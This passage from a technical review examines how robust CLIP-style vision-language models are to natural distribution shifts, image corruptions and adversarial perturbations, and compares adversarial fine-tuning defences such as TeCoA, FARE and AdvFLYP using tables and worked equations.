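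Methods that trained on attacked clips outperformed the others, including Tian and Xu's defence, by 10.9 points. The new method beat the next best by 2.28 points, but this difference is less certain because the test used the same attack the new method had trained on. The 10.9-point gap is better evidence that training on perturbed clips helps more than rearranging the features, because the methods trained on attacked clips included ordinary adversarial training with PGD, which did not use the new attack.

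Even so, these models' uneven reliance on their inputs remained a problem. In one undefended classifier, hiding part of the video lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than hiding the same share of the sound. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* criticises most earlier methods for attacking every input alike during training. It finds that attacks are stronger when they concentrate the perturbation on the more sensitive inputs, and it adjusts the training to match. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes work by Wang and colleagues in which training on attacks against just one input made a fused model easier to attack through its other inputs.

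### Are images weaker than text?

A defence could concentrate on one type of input if that type were always the weakest. In a thesis, Fernandes reviews earlier studies in which attacks on images or video did more damage than attacks on text. Fernandes considers four possible reasons: the inputs may carry different amounts of information, the fusion method may favour one of them, the training data may matter, or the attacks may be better developed for images. Fernandes finds the most support for the fusion method but calls the evidence inconclusive.

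*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) claims that CLIP's image input is consistently more vulnerable than its text input. The study used the Hateful Memes dataset, where a classifier decides whether a meme is hateful from its image and caption. It attacked the image, the text or both, and then retrained one or both encoders on attacked examples. The table gives F1 scores.

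| Attacked input and retraining | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Image and text | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Image and text, image encoder retrained | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| Image and text, text encoder retrained | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| Image and text, both encoders retrained | 69.89 | 71.39 |

These scores contradict the claim that images are the weaker input. Attacks on text lowered F1 slightly more than attacks on images, by 0.45 points with FGSM and 0.05 with PGD, though neither difference is meaningful. The study also reports that attacks on images moved the embeddings further, but this does not necessarily make images weaker, because a large shift changes the label only if it goes towards the other class.

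Retraining both encoders did not bring complete recovery, contrary to a second claim. Its best score was 71.39, or 3.61 points below the clean score. Under PGD, retraining the image encoder alone did just as well. Retraining both was clearly better only under FGSM.

The attacks seem weak. An attacker with full access to an undefended two-class classifier can usually reverse almost every prediction, which would bring F1 close to zero, but here PGD on both inputs left F1 at 61.12. A stronger attack might show that images are more vulnerable than text, or the reverse.

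## Natural shifts and image corruptions in CLIP-style classifiers

Zero-shot CLIP loses much less accuracy than ordinary image classifiers under a natural distribution shift, where the test photographs come from a new source. This is the best-known robustness result for a contrastive model, but researchers disagree about whether the contrastive loss contributes much to it.

### Effective robustness

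Radford and colleagues compared a ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labels, with their best CLIP model, used zero-shot. Both models label 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet and on five other datasets that share its class names.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
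| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black and white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The last row exaggerates the difference. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a ResNet-101, which has a very similar design, was bound to do badly.

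Two models rarely have the same clean accuracy, and the more accurate one usually does better under a shift as well. Effective robustness corrects for this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it with a baseline curve β, fitted to the results of many ImageNet-trained models. The curve predicts a model's accuracy under the shift from its accuracy on the original test. The effective robustness of a new model f is

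ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_original(f))

If the ResNet-101 lies on the curve, β(76.2) is 64.3 for ImageNetV2, and CLIP's effective robustness on that dataset is 70.1 − 64.3 = 5.8 points. An ImageNet model that moves up the curve gains accuracy on both tests but no effective robustness.

A worse model can have higher effective robustness, because random guessing is equally accurate before and after a shift. Fang and colleagues varied CLIP's class prompts in over a hundred ways, including by putting random words around the class name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but mixing the model's outputs with random guesses raised it just as much for the same loss of accuracy.

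### The case for the training data

Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's advantage. Apart from the class sentences, the possible causes were the size of the training set, the choice of images, the captions and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because earlier studies had found that training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 labelled ImageNet training images. They trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch either on the captions with a contrastive loss or on the labels with an ordinary classification loss. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, but both types of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift,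 far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

Another experiment kept a varied image collection but discarded most of the language. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average under shift. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on the same photographs with SimCLR, an image-only contrastive method that matches two altered copies of each image. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's.

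SimCLR is also contrastive, so this result is evidence against captions as the source of robustness, but not against the contrastive loss. To test the loss, Fang and colleagues evaluated three image-only methods (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) pretrained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. Changing the images from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness, while changing the loss or the type of supervision did not. These experiments do not rule out the possibility that captions and a contrastive loss help only when the model is trained on hundreds of millions of varied images. Testing this would require training an ordinary classifier on CLIP's 400 million images, which have no class labels.

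Some of the test sets may not be much of a shift for CLIP. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that test sets with a different visual style overlap with LAION-400M, a public web collection about the same size as CLIP's training set. A model trained on thousands of sketches of dogs does not have to generalise far to recognise another.

### The case for captions and the contrastive loss

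In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the loss and the captions also affect robustness. Their theory separates a core feature, which defines the class, from a spurious feature, which accompanies it in the training data. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a supervised classifier tends to learn the grass, because grass varies less than cows do.

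In the simplest version, there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The core feature c equals y plus random variation r with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature is close to a, which equals y in nearly all training examples but is random in the test. For linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the similarity between an image and a text is a weighted sum of products of their features. The weights are the covariances between image features and text features in the training pairs. The core feature gets a weight of 2, of which 1 comes from the difference between the classes and 1 from the variation within them. The background gets a weight of about 1. An image's score for class 1 is then roughly

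2c + a

and its score for class −1 is the negative of this.

Suppose a cow (y = 1) appears on the wrong background (a = −1). Its score is 2(1 + r) − 1 = 1 + 2r, which is positive when r is above −0.5, or 69% of the time. On the usual background the score is 3 + 2r, which is positive 93% of the time, so the average accuracy is 81%. A classifier that ignored the background would reach only 84%, because the core feature is sometimes misleading. For supervised training, an earlier theorem limits accuracy to two thirds overall and one third on the wrong background.

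The core feature has a weight of 2 only if the captions describe how each cow looks. If they mentioned only "cow" and "grass", the weight would fall to 1. The score on the wrong background would be r, and the model would be right only half the time.

Captions can also help by describing objects from other classes. If the caption of a wolf photograph mentions the bare trees behind the wolf, the model can learn that trees are not always green. The label "wolf" alone gives a classifier no reason to learn this. Xue and colleagues prove that contrastive training can reach 100% accuracy under such a shift if there are enough classes. In their numerical example, supervised training reaches at most 60% accuracy, but the 100% guarantee for contrastive training requires about 3,600 classes at the same feature strengths.

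For most of their tests on real photographs, Xue and colleagues froze OpenAI's CLIP encoders and trained small three-layer networks on top. They used two captioned collections, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and compared CLIP's loss with an ordinary classification loss. On Conceptual Captions they also tested SimCLR and SupCon, a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as matches, and trained a linear classifier after each. They varied the width of the small networks, which gave a range of clean accuracies. At a given clean accuracy, the networks trained with CLIP's loss did best on six versions of ImageNet, while the other three methods performed almost identically. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage.

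All the methods used the same images and the same frozen image encoder, which had already learned from 400 million web images. Only the CLIP version also used OpenAI's pretrained text encoder. The other three ended in a classifier trained on labels, a step that Radford and colleagues had found to reduce CLIP's robustness. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about how to use a robust encoder than about how to produce one. The CLIP version's practical advantage was also small, since it was less accurate than the supervised version on clean images and about equally accurate under shift.

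In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained whole models from scratch after removing from CLIP's loss all mismatched pairs whose image and caption came from the same class, so that a photograph of one cow no longer pushed away the caption of another. This reduced robustness. Gupta and colleagues had blamed similar pairs, treated as mismatches despite sharing a class, for narrow margins in image-only models. With captions, such pairs may help because the model has to attend to the cows themselves to tell them apart.

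### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies mostly address different questions. Fang and colleagues asked what caused the large advantage of OpenAI's model, while Xue and colleagues asked whether the contrastive loss can help when the training images are held fixed. The loss could have a small effect even if the data have a large one.

The two studies disagree, however, about whether detailed captions improve robustness. Fang and colleagues found that captions containing little more than the class name gave the same effective robustness as full Flickr text, while Xue and colleagues found that reducing captions to labels made models less robust. The quality of the Flickr text may explain the difference. One title in the data, "Reflected Duck", says little about the duck's appearance, and the theory predicts little benefit from such captions. Neither study tested this directly by training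 models from scratch on the same photographs with poor and rich captions.

The training data are still the better explanation for differences as large as those in the first table. Of the factors that Fang and colleagues varied, only the training data changed effective robustness by a large amount.

### CyCLIP's consistency terms

Goel, Bansal and colleagues (2022) changed the loss itself in *CyCLIP*. InfoNCE makes each image prefer its own caption but places few demands on the distances within each modality. An image can therefore be closest to the "dog" sentence while its nearest neighbours among the images are cats. CyCLIP adds two penalties to CLIP's loss, each summed over all pairs i and j in the batch:

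cross-modal consistency: (uᵢ·vⱼ − uⱼ·vᵢ)²

in-modal consistency: (uᵢ·uⱼ − vᵢ·vⱼ)²

In the batch of three pairs from the first section, the similarity was 0.20 between the dog photo and the cat caption, and 0.25 between the cat photo and the dog caption. The cross-modal penalty is the square of the difference, 0.05², or 0.0025. If the two photos had a similarity of 0.6 to each other and their captions had a similarity of 0.8, the in-modal penalty would be 0.2², or 0.04.

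After training on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, CyCLIP outperformed CLIP by a relative 10% to 27% under natural shifts. The relative gains on ordinary test sets were similar, at 10% to 24%. On ImageNet, for example, accuracy rose from about 20% to 22%. The improvement under shift may therefore come from a better model overall, with no added effective robustness. Neither of CyCLIP's penalties compares an image with an altered copy of itself, so the method does not directly limit how far a small change to an image moves its embedding.

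### Matching distorted images to clean ones

CLIP has a weaker record on noise, blur and missing pixels. In an early test, *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021) froze a CLIP ResNet-101 and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of distorted images from 100 ImageNet classes. With half the pixels blacked out, accuracy was 41.3%, against 46.3% for a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet's labels. The ImageNet network had the advantage of having already learned these classes, but CLIP was still slightly ahead under the lightest noise. As the noise grew, CLIP fell far behind.

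To repair the embeddings, Ravula and colleagues used a contrastive loss that compares distorted images with clean ones:

1. Make two copies of CLIP's image encoder, a fixed "teacher" and a trainable "student".
2. Give a batch of clean images to the teacher and distorted versions of them to the student.
3. Train the student with InfoNCE, so that its embedding of each distorted image picks out the teacher's embedding of the original from the whole batch.
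4. Freeze the student and train a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled, distorted images.

Unlike CLIP's own loss, this loss includes altered copies of the training images, so it acts directly on how far a distortion moves an embedding. The next table compares the result with three alternatives. In the fine-tuned version, the whole ImageNet network was trained on labelled, distorted images. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

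| Distortion | CLIP, frozen | ImageNet network, frozen | ImageNet network, fine-tuned | CLIP, matched to clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels masked | 41.3% | 46.3% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% of pixels masked | 14.5% | 23.1% | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| Mild blur | 51.2% | 65.8% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
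| Strong blur | 22.3% | 45.4% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

The student's embeddings ended up close to the clean ones. A classifier trained only on the original encoder's embeddings of clean images scored 80.1% on the student's embeddings of images with half their pixels masked. Training that only pulled matching embeddings together, without pushing mismatched ones apart, gave worse results on heavily masked images, so the contrast between images helps. But most of the improvement probably comes from training on distorted images, since ordinary fine-tuning also raised the ImageNet network's accuracy from 46.3% to 77.5%.

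The benefit was mostly limited to distortions like those in training. Ravula and colleagues trained a student on noise and blur, then compared it with an ImageNet network fine-tuned only on clean images, using 19 types of corruption. The student did better on the four types of noise, on pixelation and on glass blur, but worse on the other 13. Under changed brightness, for example, it scored 72.6% and the ImageNet network scored 86.0%.

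### Corruption results for newer models

Later CLIP-style models, with larger training sets and transformer image encoders, still have trouble with strong corruptions. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) tested zero-shot classification into 1,000 classes with a public CLIP-style model trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. The test images came from ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, at the highest of its five severity levels.

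| Group | Accuracy by corruption type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 6.0%, impulse 6.1%, shot 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Blur | defocus 28.2%, motion 19.1%, zoom 17.7%, glass 11.8% | 19.2% |
| Digital | pixelation 36.9%, JPEG 36.8%, contrast 17.9%, elastic 13.4% | 26.2% |
| Weather and light | brightness 54.8%, fog 34.4%, snow 27.8%, frost 27.3% | 36.1% |

The same model scored 67.0% on clean ImageNet and 74.4% on ImageNet-R, so it handles paintings far better than noisy photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) likewise found that, of 19 corruptions, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across several encoders. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and found that the encoder's design strongly affects robustness to blur.

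Better class sentences hardly improve accuracy on corrupted images. In Adachi and colleagues' test, averaging 80 templates raised mean accuracy from 23.1% to 24.0%, and naming the corruption in the sentence lowered it to 22.7%. The problem is in the image embeddings, which become more alike under corruption. The modality gap, measured as the distance between image and text embeddings, hardly changes, from 1.291 for clean images to 1.299 under Gaussian noise.

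Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured the same crowding on CIFAR-100, across 15 corruptions at five severities. The variance between the average embeddings of different classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Severity affects both quantities, so the correlation alone does not prove that the crowding causes the errors. Bao and colleagues offer a simple model of how it could. Suppose an embedding has a class signal of squared length M, other image content of squared length B, and a corruption pattern and random noise of squared lengths D and E at severity 1. After the encoder scales the embedding to length 1, the variance between two classes is

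M / (M + B + s²D + s²E)

where s is the severity. If the corruption adds as much squared length as the original content had, the variance halves. In this model the class signal is still present, but the encoder spends part of a fixed length on describing the fog or the blur. This departs from the ideal in Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem, where contrastive training discards any detail that the caption does not share.

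Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared CLIP with two similar models, ALIGN and SigLIP, in six fields that included driving, medicine and satellite imaging, with different corruptions for each field. CLIP had the lowest average error under corruption in all six, though not always the highest clean accuracy. On clean driving scenes, ALIGN was 86% accurate and CLIP 74%, but under corruption ALIGN made 1.05 times as many errors as CLIP. In a test on facial expressions, even mild noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance, while CLIP and SigLIP held up. The CLIP model was large and the SigLIP model was not, so the results cannot be used to rank the training losses. Smaller versions of CLIP made up to 1.65 times as many errors as the large one.

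ImageNet-C may also be a poor test of unseen corruptions because, as Li and colleagues point out, web collections already contain noisy, blurred and compressed photographs. They built LAION-C, a task with 16 broad classes, from six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. The CLIP models in the next table were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so these are not zero-shot results.

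| Model | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitches | Light-dark grid | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| CLIP, base size | 36.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 36.4% |
| Supervised, base size | 46.4% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| EVA, giant | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
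| Best human | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |

At base size, the supervised model beats CLIP on every distortion except stickers, although it also divides the image into smaller patches, which may help. EVA, the best model overall, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which could explain its lead on images covered by shapes and stickers. However, EVA still relied indirectly on contrastive training, because its targets were features from a CLIP encoder.

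Training on the exact distortions helped far more than any of these differences in pretraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another large CLIP model on the distorted images, and its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. They did this to show that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they advise against such training as a defence.

### Natural robustness and deliberate attacks

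A model's robustness to natural shifts is a poor predictor of its robustness to attack. If Fang and colleagues are right, CLIP handles sketches and unusual angles because its training images were so varied. But images collected from the web don't include any optimised against the trained encoder.

Results for random noise are just as misleading about robustness to attacks. In Ravula and colleagues' test, noise with σ = 0.1 typically changed a colour value by about 25 steps out of 255, and a classifier on CLIP's embeddings still scored 75.2%. Attacks that change each value by only a few steps can reduce an ordinary CLIP model's accuracy almost to zero, because their changes are coordinated and add up instead of mostly cancelling out as random noise does.

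Failure under random noise is more informative about a model's adversarial robustness than success is. If random changes within some budget make a model misclassify an image, an attacker with the same budget can do so too. But the noise in the hardest ImageNet-C tests is far larger than the usual attack budgets, so a low score on those tests does not show how a model would perform against an attack at 4/255.

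Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested a "robust CLIP", apparently a version fine-tuned on attacked images, on unaltered photographs. The model scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP.

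## Contrastive fine-tuning on attacked images

Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to deliberate attacks on the image. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small CLIP model against ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on Oxford Pets, which contains photographs of cat and dog breeds. It fell from 83.9% to 0.7% on photographs of food, and from 20.1% to 0.0% on aircraft models.

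The most common defence is adversarial fine-tuning on attacked images, which takes far less computation than the original training. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues estimate that two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% as much. The methods below update the image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged. They differ mainly in what the embedding of an attacked image has to match: the name of its class, the image's original embedding, or a caption.

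### Matching attacked images to class names

The first method of this kind was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. The text encoder embeds the class sentences before training, and these embeddings stay fixed. One training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
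2. For each image, run PGD to find the change within the budget that most increases the classification loss.
3. Compute the same loss on the attacked images.
4. Update the image encoder's weights to reduce that loss.

The attacker and the training pull the same quantity in opposite directions, which gives a min-max problem:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(zᵢ, yᵢ)

L(z, y) = −log [ exp(s_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(s_k(z)) ]

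Here xᵢ is a clean image, yᵢ its class, zᵢ its attacked version and θ the weights of the image encoder. The score s_k(z) is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the sentence for class k. Some versions divide this similarity by the temperature τ. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately.

The attack on the dog photo in the first section lowered the probability of "dog" from 69% to 42% and so raised the loss from 0.37 to 0.86. The gradient of the loss then pulls the attacked image towards the dog sentence with a weight of 0.58 (1 minus 0.42). It pushes the image away from the cat sentence with a weight of 0.52 and from the truck sentence with a weight of 0.06. After many such updates, the same perturbation should no longer make the classifier label the photo "cat".

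TeCoA's loss is the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with the list of class names replacing the batch's captions, so all dog photographs share one target. This makes it an ordinary classification loss for a classifier whose final weights are text embeddings. The use of text matters because conventional adversarial training uses numbered labels and leaves out the text encoder. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, such training breaks the link between images and texts and destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability. Mao and colleagues report that TeCoA raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

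Several later methods keep this loss and add terms that keep the model close to the original CLIP. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which compares the fine-tuned model's class probabilities for each attacked image with the original CLIP's output for the same image and with the fine-tuned model's output for the clean image. TGA-ZSR instead compares attention maps, which record the parts of the image that matter most for the class name.

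Confidence weighting concentrates training on images whose predicted class the attack changes or nearly changes. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, measure how far the class probabilities under attack diverge from the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image. They multiply this divergence by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model still gives the correct class. The attacked dog photo would get a weight of 0.58, while an image whose correct class kept a probability of 95% would get 0.05. Another term keeps each attacked image's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the same attacked image. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that their method has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR and uses less memory.

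### Matching attacked images to their original embeddings

TeCoA's loss constrains only the scores for the classes in the training set. An encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet can satisfy it while moving embeddings in ways that spoil the scores for other classes, such as types of aircraft. Schlarmann and colleagues avoid this with FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for a clean image x is

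L(x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original image encoder, kept frozen, and φ is the copy in training. PGD looks for the attacked image z whose embedding lies furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and the update brings it back.

A small distance between these embeddings limits the change in every class score, including scores for classes that never appeared in training. Write u for φ(z), v for φ₀(x) and t for the embedding of any class sentence. The change in cosine similarity is

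cos(u, t) − cos(v, t) = (u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖) · t/‖t‖

Since t/‖t‖ has length 1, the change cannot exceed the length of the bracket. The bracket can be split into two parts:

u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ = (u − v)/‖v‖ + u(1/‖u‖ − 1/‖v‖)

The first part has length ‖u − v‖/‖v‖. The second has length |‖v‖ − ‖u‖|/‖v‖, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Exchanging u and v gives the same result with ‖u‖ in the denominator, so

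|cos(u, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ 2‖u − v‖ / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)

Schlarmann and colleagues state this theorem for the two encoders' embeddings of one image, but the proof works for any two vectors. If v has length 10 and the attacked embedding is 0.5 away from it, no class score can change by more than 0.1, so a prediction with a margin above 0.2 is safe whatever the class names are. Like the earlier margin bound, this guarantee depends on how far the embedding moves. Training reduces this distance for ImageNet photographs under PGD, but does not ensure that it is equally small for a satellite image or under a better attack.

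Schlarmann and colleagues measured the distance on 500 ImageNet test images at a budget of 4/255. The table gives the average squared distance from the original embedding of the clean image.

| Image encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's fine-tuning moves CLIP's embeddings a long way, and an attack then barely moves them further. FARE keeps both shifts small, which also helps systems that use the embedding for something other than cosine similarity. LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, depends on the embedding's length as well as its direction, and TeCoA's loss does not constrain the length. With the encoders in the table, LLaVA's average score on clean captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 for ordinary CLIP,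 65.0 for FARE and 55.2 for TeCoA.

Neither FARE nor Sim-CLIP is a contrastive method, since their losses contain no negative pairs. Hossain and Imteaj proposed Sim-CLIP in 2024. It trains the encoder to raise the cosine similarity between its embeddings of the clean and attacked versions of an image. An encoder could satisfy such a loss by giving every image the same embedding. To discourage this, Sim-CLIP treats one of the two embeddings as fixed when it computes each update.

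### Matching attacked images to captions

A class name describes only a small part of a photograph. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, 2025) argue that this affects the attacks used in training as much as the targets. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with different objectives and measured the results in CLIP's embedding space. The table gives the cosine similarity of the attacked image to three things.

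| Objective of the attack | Clean image | Class sentence | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Away from the class sentence (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the original embedding (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Away from the original embedding and the caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack mainly hides the object named by the class label and leaves much of the rest of the scene recognisable. Training on such images does little to protect a model's recognition of colours, textures and backgrounds, which another dataset's classes may depend on.

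The last row gives the objective of Waseda and colleagues' own method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning). A vision-language model first writes a description of about 50 words for each training image. The loss for an attacked image is then FARE's squared distance plus ten times the image-to-text half of InfoNCE, which compares the image's similarity to its own description with its similarity to all the descriptions in the batch. Both the attack and the update use this combined loss.

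Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, go back to the full recipe that produced CLIP. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image-text pairs from the web in place of ImageNet, and CLIP's two-way loss in place of a classification loss:

min_θ max_{δ₁, …, δ_N} L_CLIP( {(xᵢ + δᵢ, tᵢ)} )

where each perturbation δᵢ must stay within the budget. PGD has to optimise the perturbations of a whole batch jointly, because every attacked image also serves as a wrong partner for the other images' captions. In a classification loss, each image can be attacked on its own.

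Web captions often describe their images poorly, and an attack against a poor caption can badly distort an embedding. Xing and colleagues therefore tested two extra loss terms. One keeps the matching probabilities of an attacked image close to those for its clean version and to the original CLIP's output, as in PMG-AFT. The other does the same for the embeddings. The first raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4% at a budget of 1/255, while the second raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%. With both, the model scored 37.7% under attack and 55.8% on clean images. Training the text encoder as well lowered these scores to 33.9% and 53.8%.

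Xing and colleagues also measured the average angle between the embeddings of clean and attacked versions of 256 ImageNet photographs. It was 34° for ordinary CLIP and under 6° for AdvFLYP with both terms. In the worked example of the margin bound, the prediction was guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts up to just under 6°, so an angle of this size could still change it when the embeddings of two class sentences are close.

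### Transfer to unseen datasets and the cost in clean accuracy

A fine-tuned model is useful as a zero-shot classifier only if its robustness carries over to classes outside the fine-tuning set. Zhu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255, both in per cent.

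| Dataset | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 87.4 / 1.0 | 62.1 / 38.4 | 65.9 / 41.2 | 79.4 / 31.1 |
| Flowers | 65.5 / 1.1 | 36.8 / 21.9 | 37.0 / 23.4 | 48.0 / 17.1 |
| Cars | 52.0 / 0.0 | 20.9 / 8.8 | 25.4 / 11.7 | 38.7 / 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 20.1 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 2.5 | 5.6 / 2.2 | 10.9 / 1.4 |
| Food | 83.9 / 0.7 | 30.0 / 13.9 | 36.6 / 18.6 | 55.3 / 11.7 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 58.5 / 1.1 | 36.7 / 19.4 | 38.0 / 22.6 | 52.4 / 14.9 |
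| Objects (Caltech101) | 85.7 / 14.7 | 71.7 / 55.5 | 75.5 / 61.1 | 81.0 / 50.7 |

The robustness carries over, but clean accuracy drops sharply. On Pets, TeCoA loses 25 points of clean accuracy and gains 37 points under attack. The tradeoff makes little sense on Aircraft, where clean accuracy falls from 20.1% to 5.3% and the model still labels only 2.5% of attacked images correctly.

TeCoA's resistance to attack differs less between the two datasets than these figures suggest. Of the images it classifies correctly when clean, it still classifies 62% correctly under attack on Pets and 47% on Aircraft. The main failure of transfer is in recognising the aircraft at all, even without an attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. FARE keeps far more of CLIP's knowledge, as its loss is designed to do, but a smaller share of its correct predictions survives the attack.

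A larger fine-tuning set reduces the damage. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model with TeCoA on the full ImageNet and tested it with the same attack budget and number of steps. The model scored 82.0% on clean Pets images and 61.2% on attacked ones. On Aircraft, it scored 13.4% on clean images and 5.4% on attacked ones. Other training settings also differed, so the extra images may not account for the whole improvement.

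Better results on the fine-tuning dataset are weak evidence of better results on unseen ones. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with more attack steps and fewer passes through ImageNet than Mao and colleagues had used. At a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, but the average over 13 other datasets was 38.2% for both models. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model with TeCoA at 2/255 raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered its average on the other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

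The attacks probably cause most of this loss, since fine-tuning on clean images does much less harm. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, average accuracy on 14 other datasets fell only from 62.0% to 60.5%, and with 100,000 web pairs it did not fall at all. TeCoA's average on these datasets was 51.4%. (The clean runs were shorter and used fewer images, so the comparison is rough.)

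Adversarial fine-tuning also removes some of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. In Xing and colleagues' tests, PMG-AFT was slightly more accurate than ordinary CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs (61.7% against 59.8%) but much less accurate on ImageNet-A (12.3% against 29.7%) and ObjectNet (21.5% against 33.3%). AdvFLYP did little better on those two, at 13.3% and 22.4%, although it trained on varied web images. Training on data like CLIP's original training set therefore does not prevent the loss.

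### Results at larger budgets

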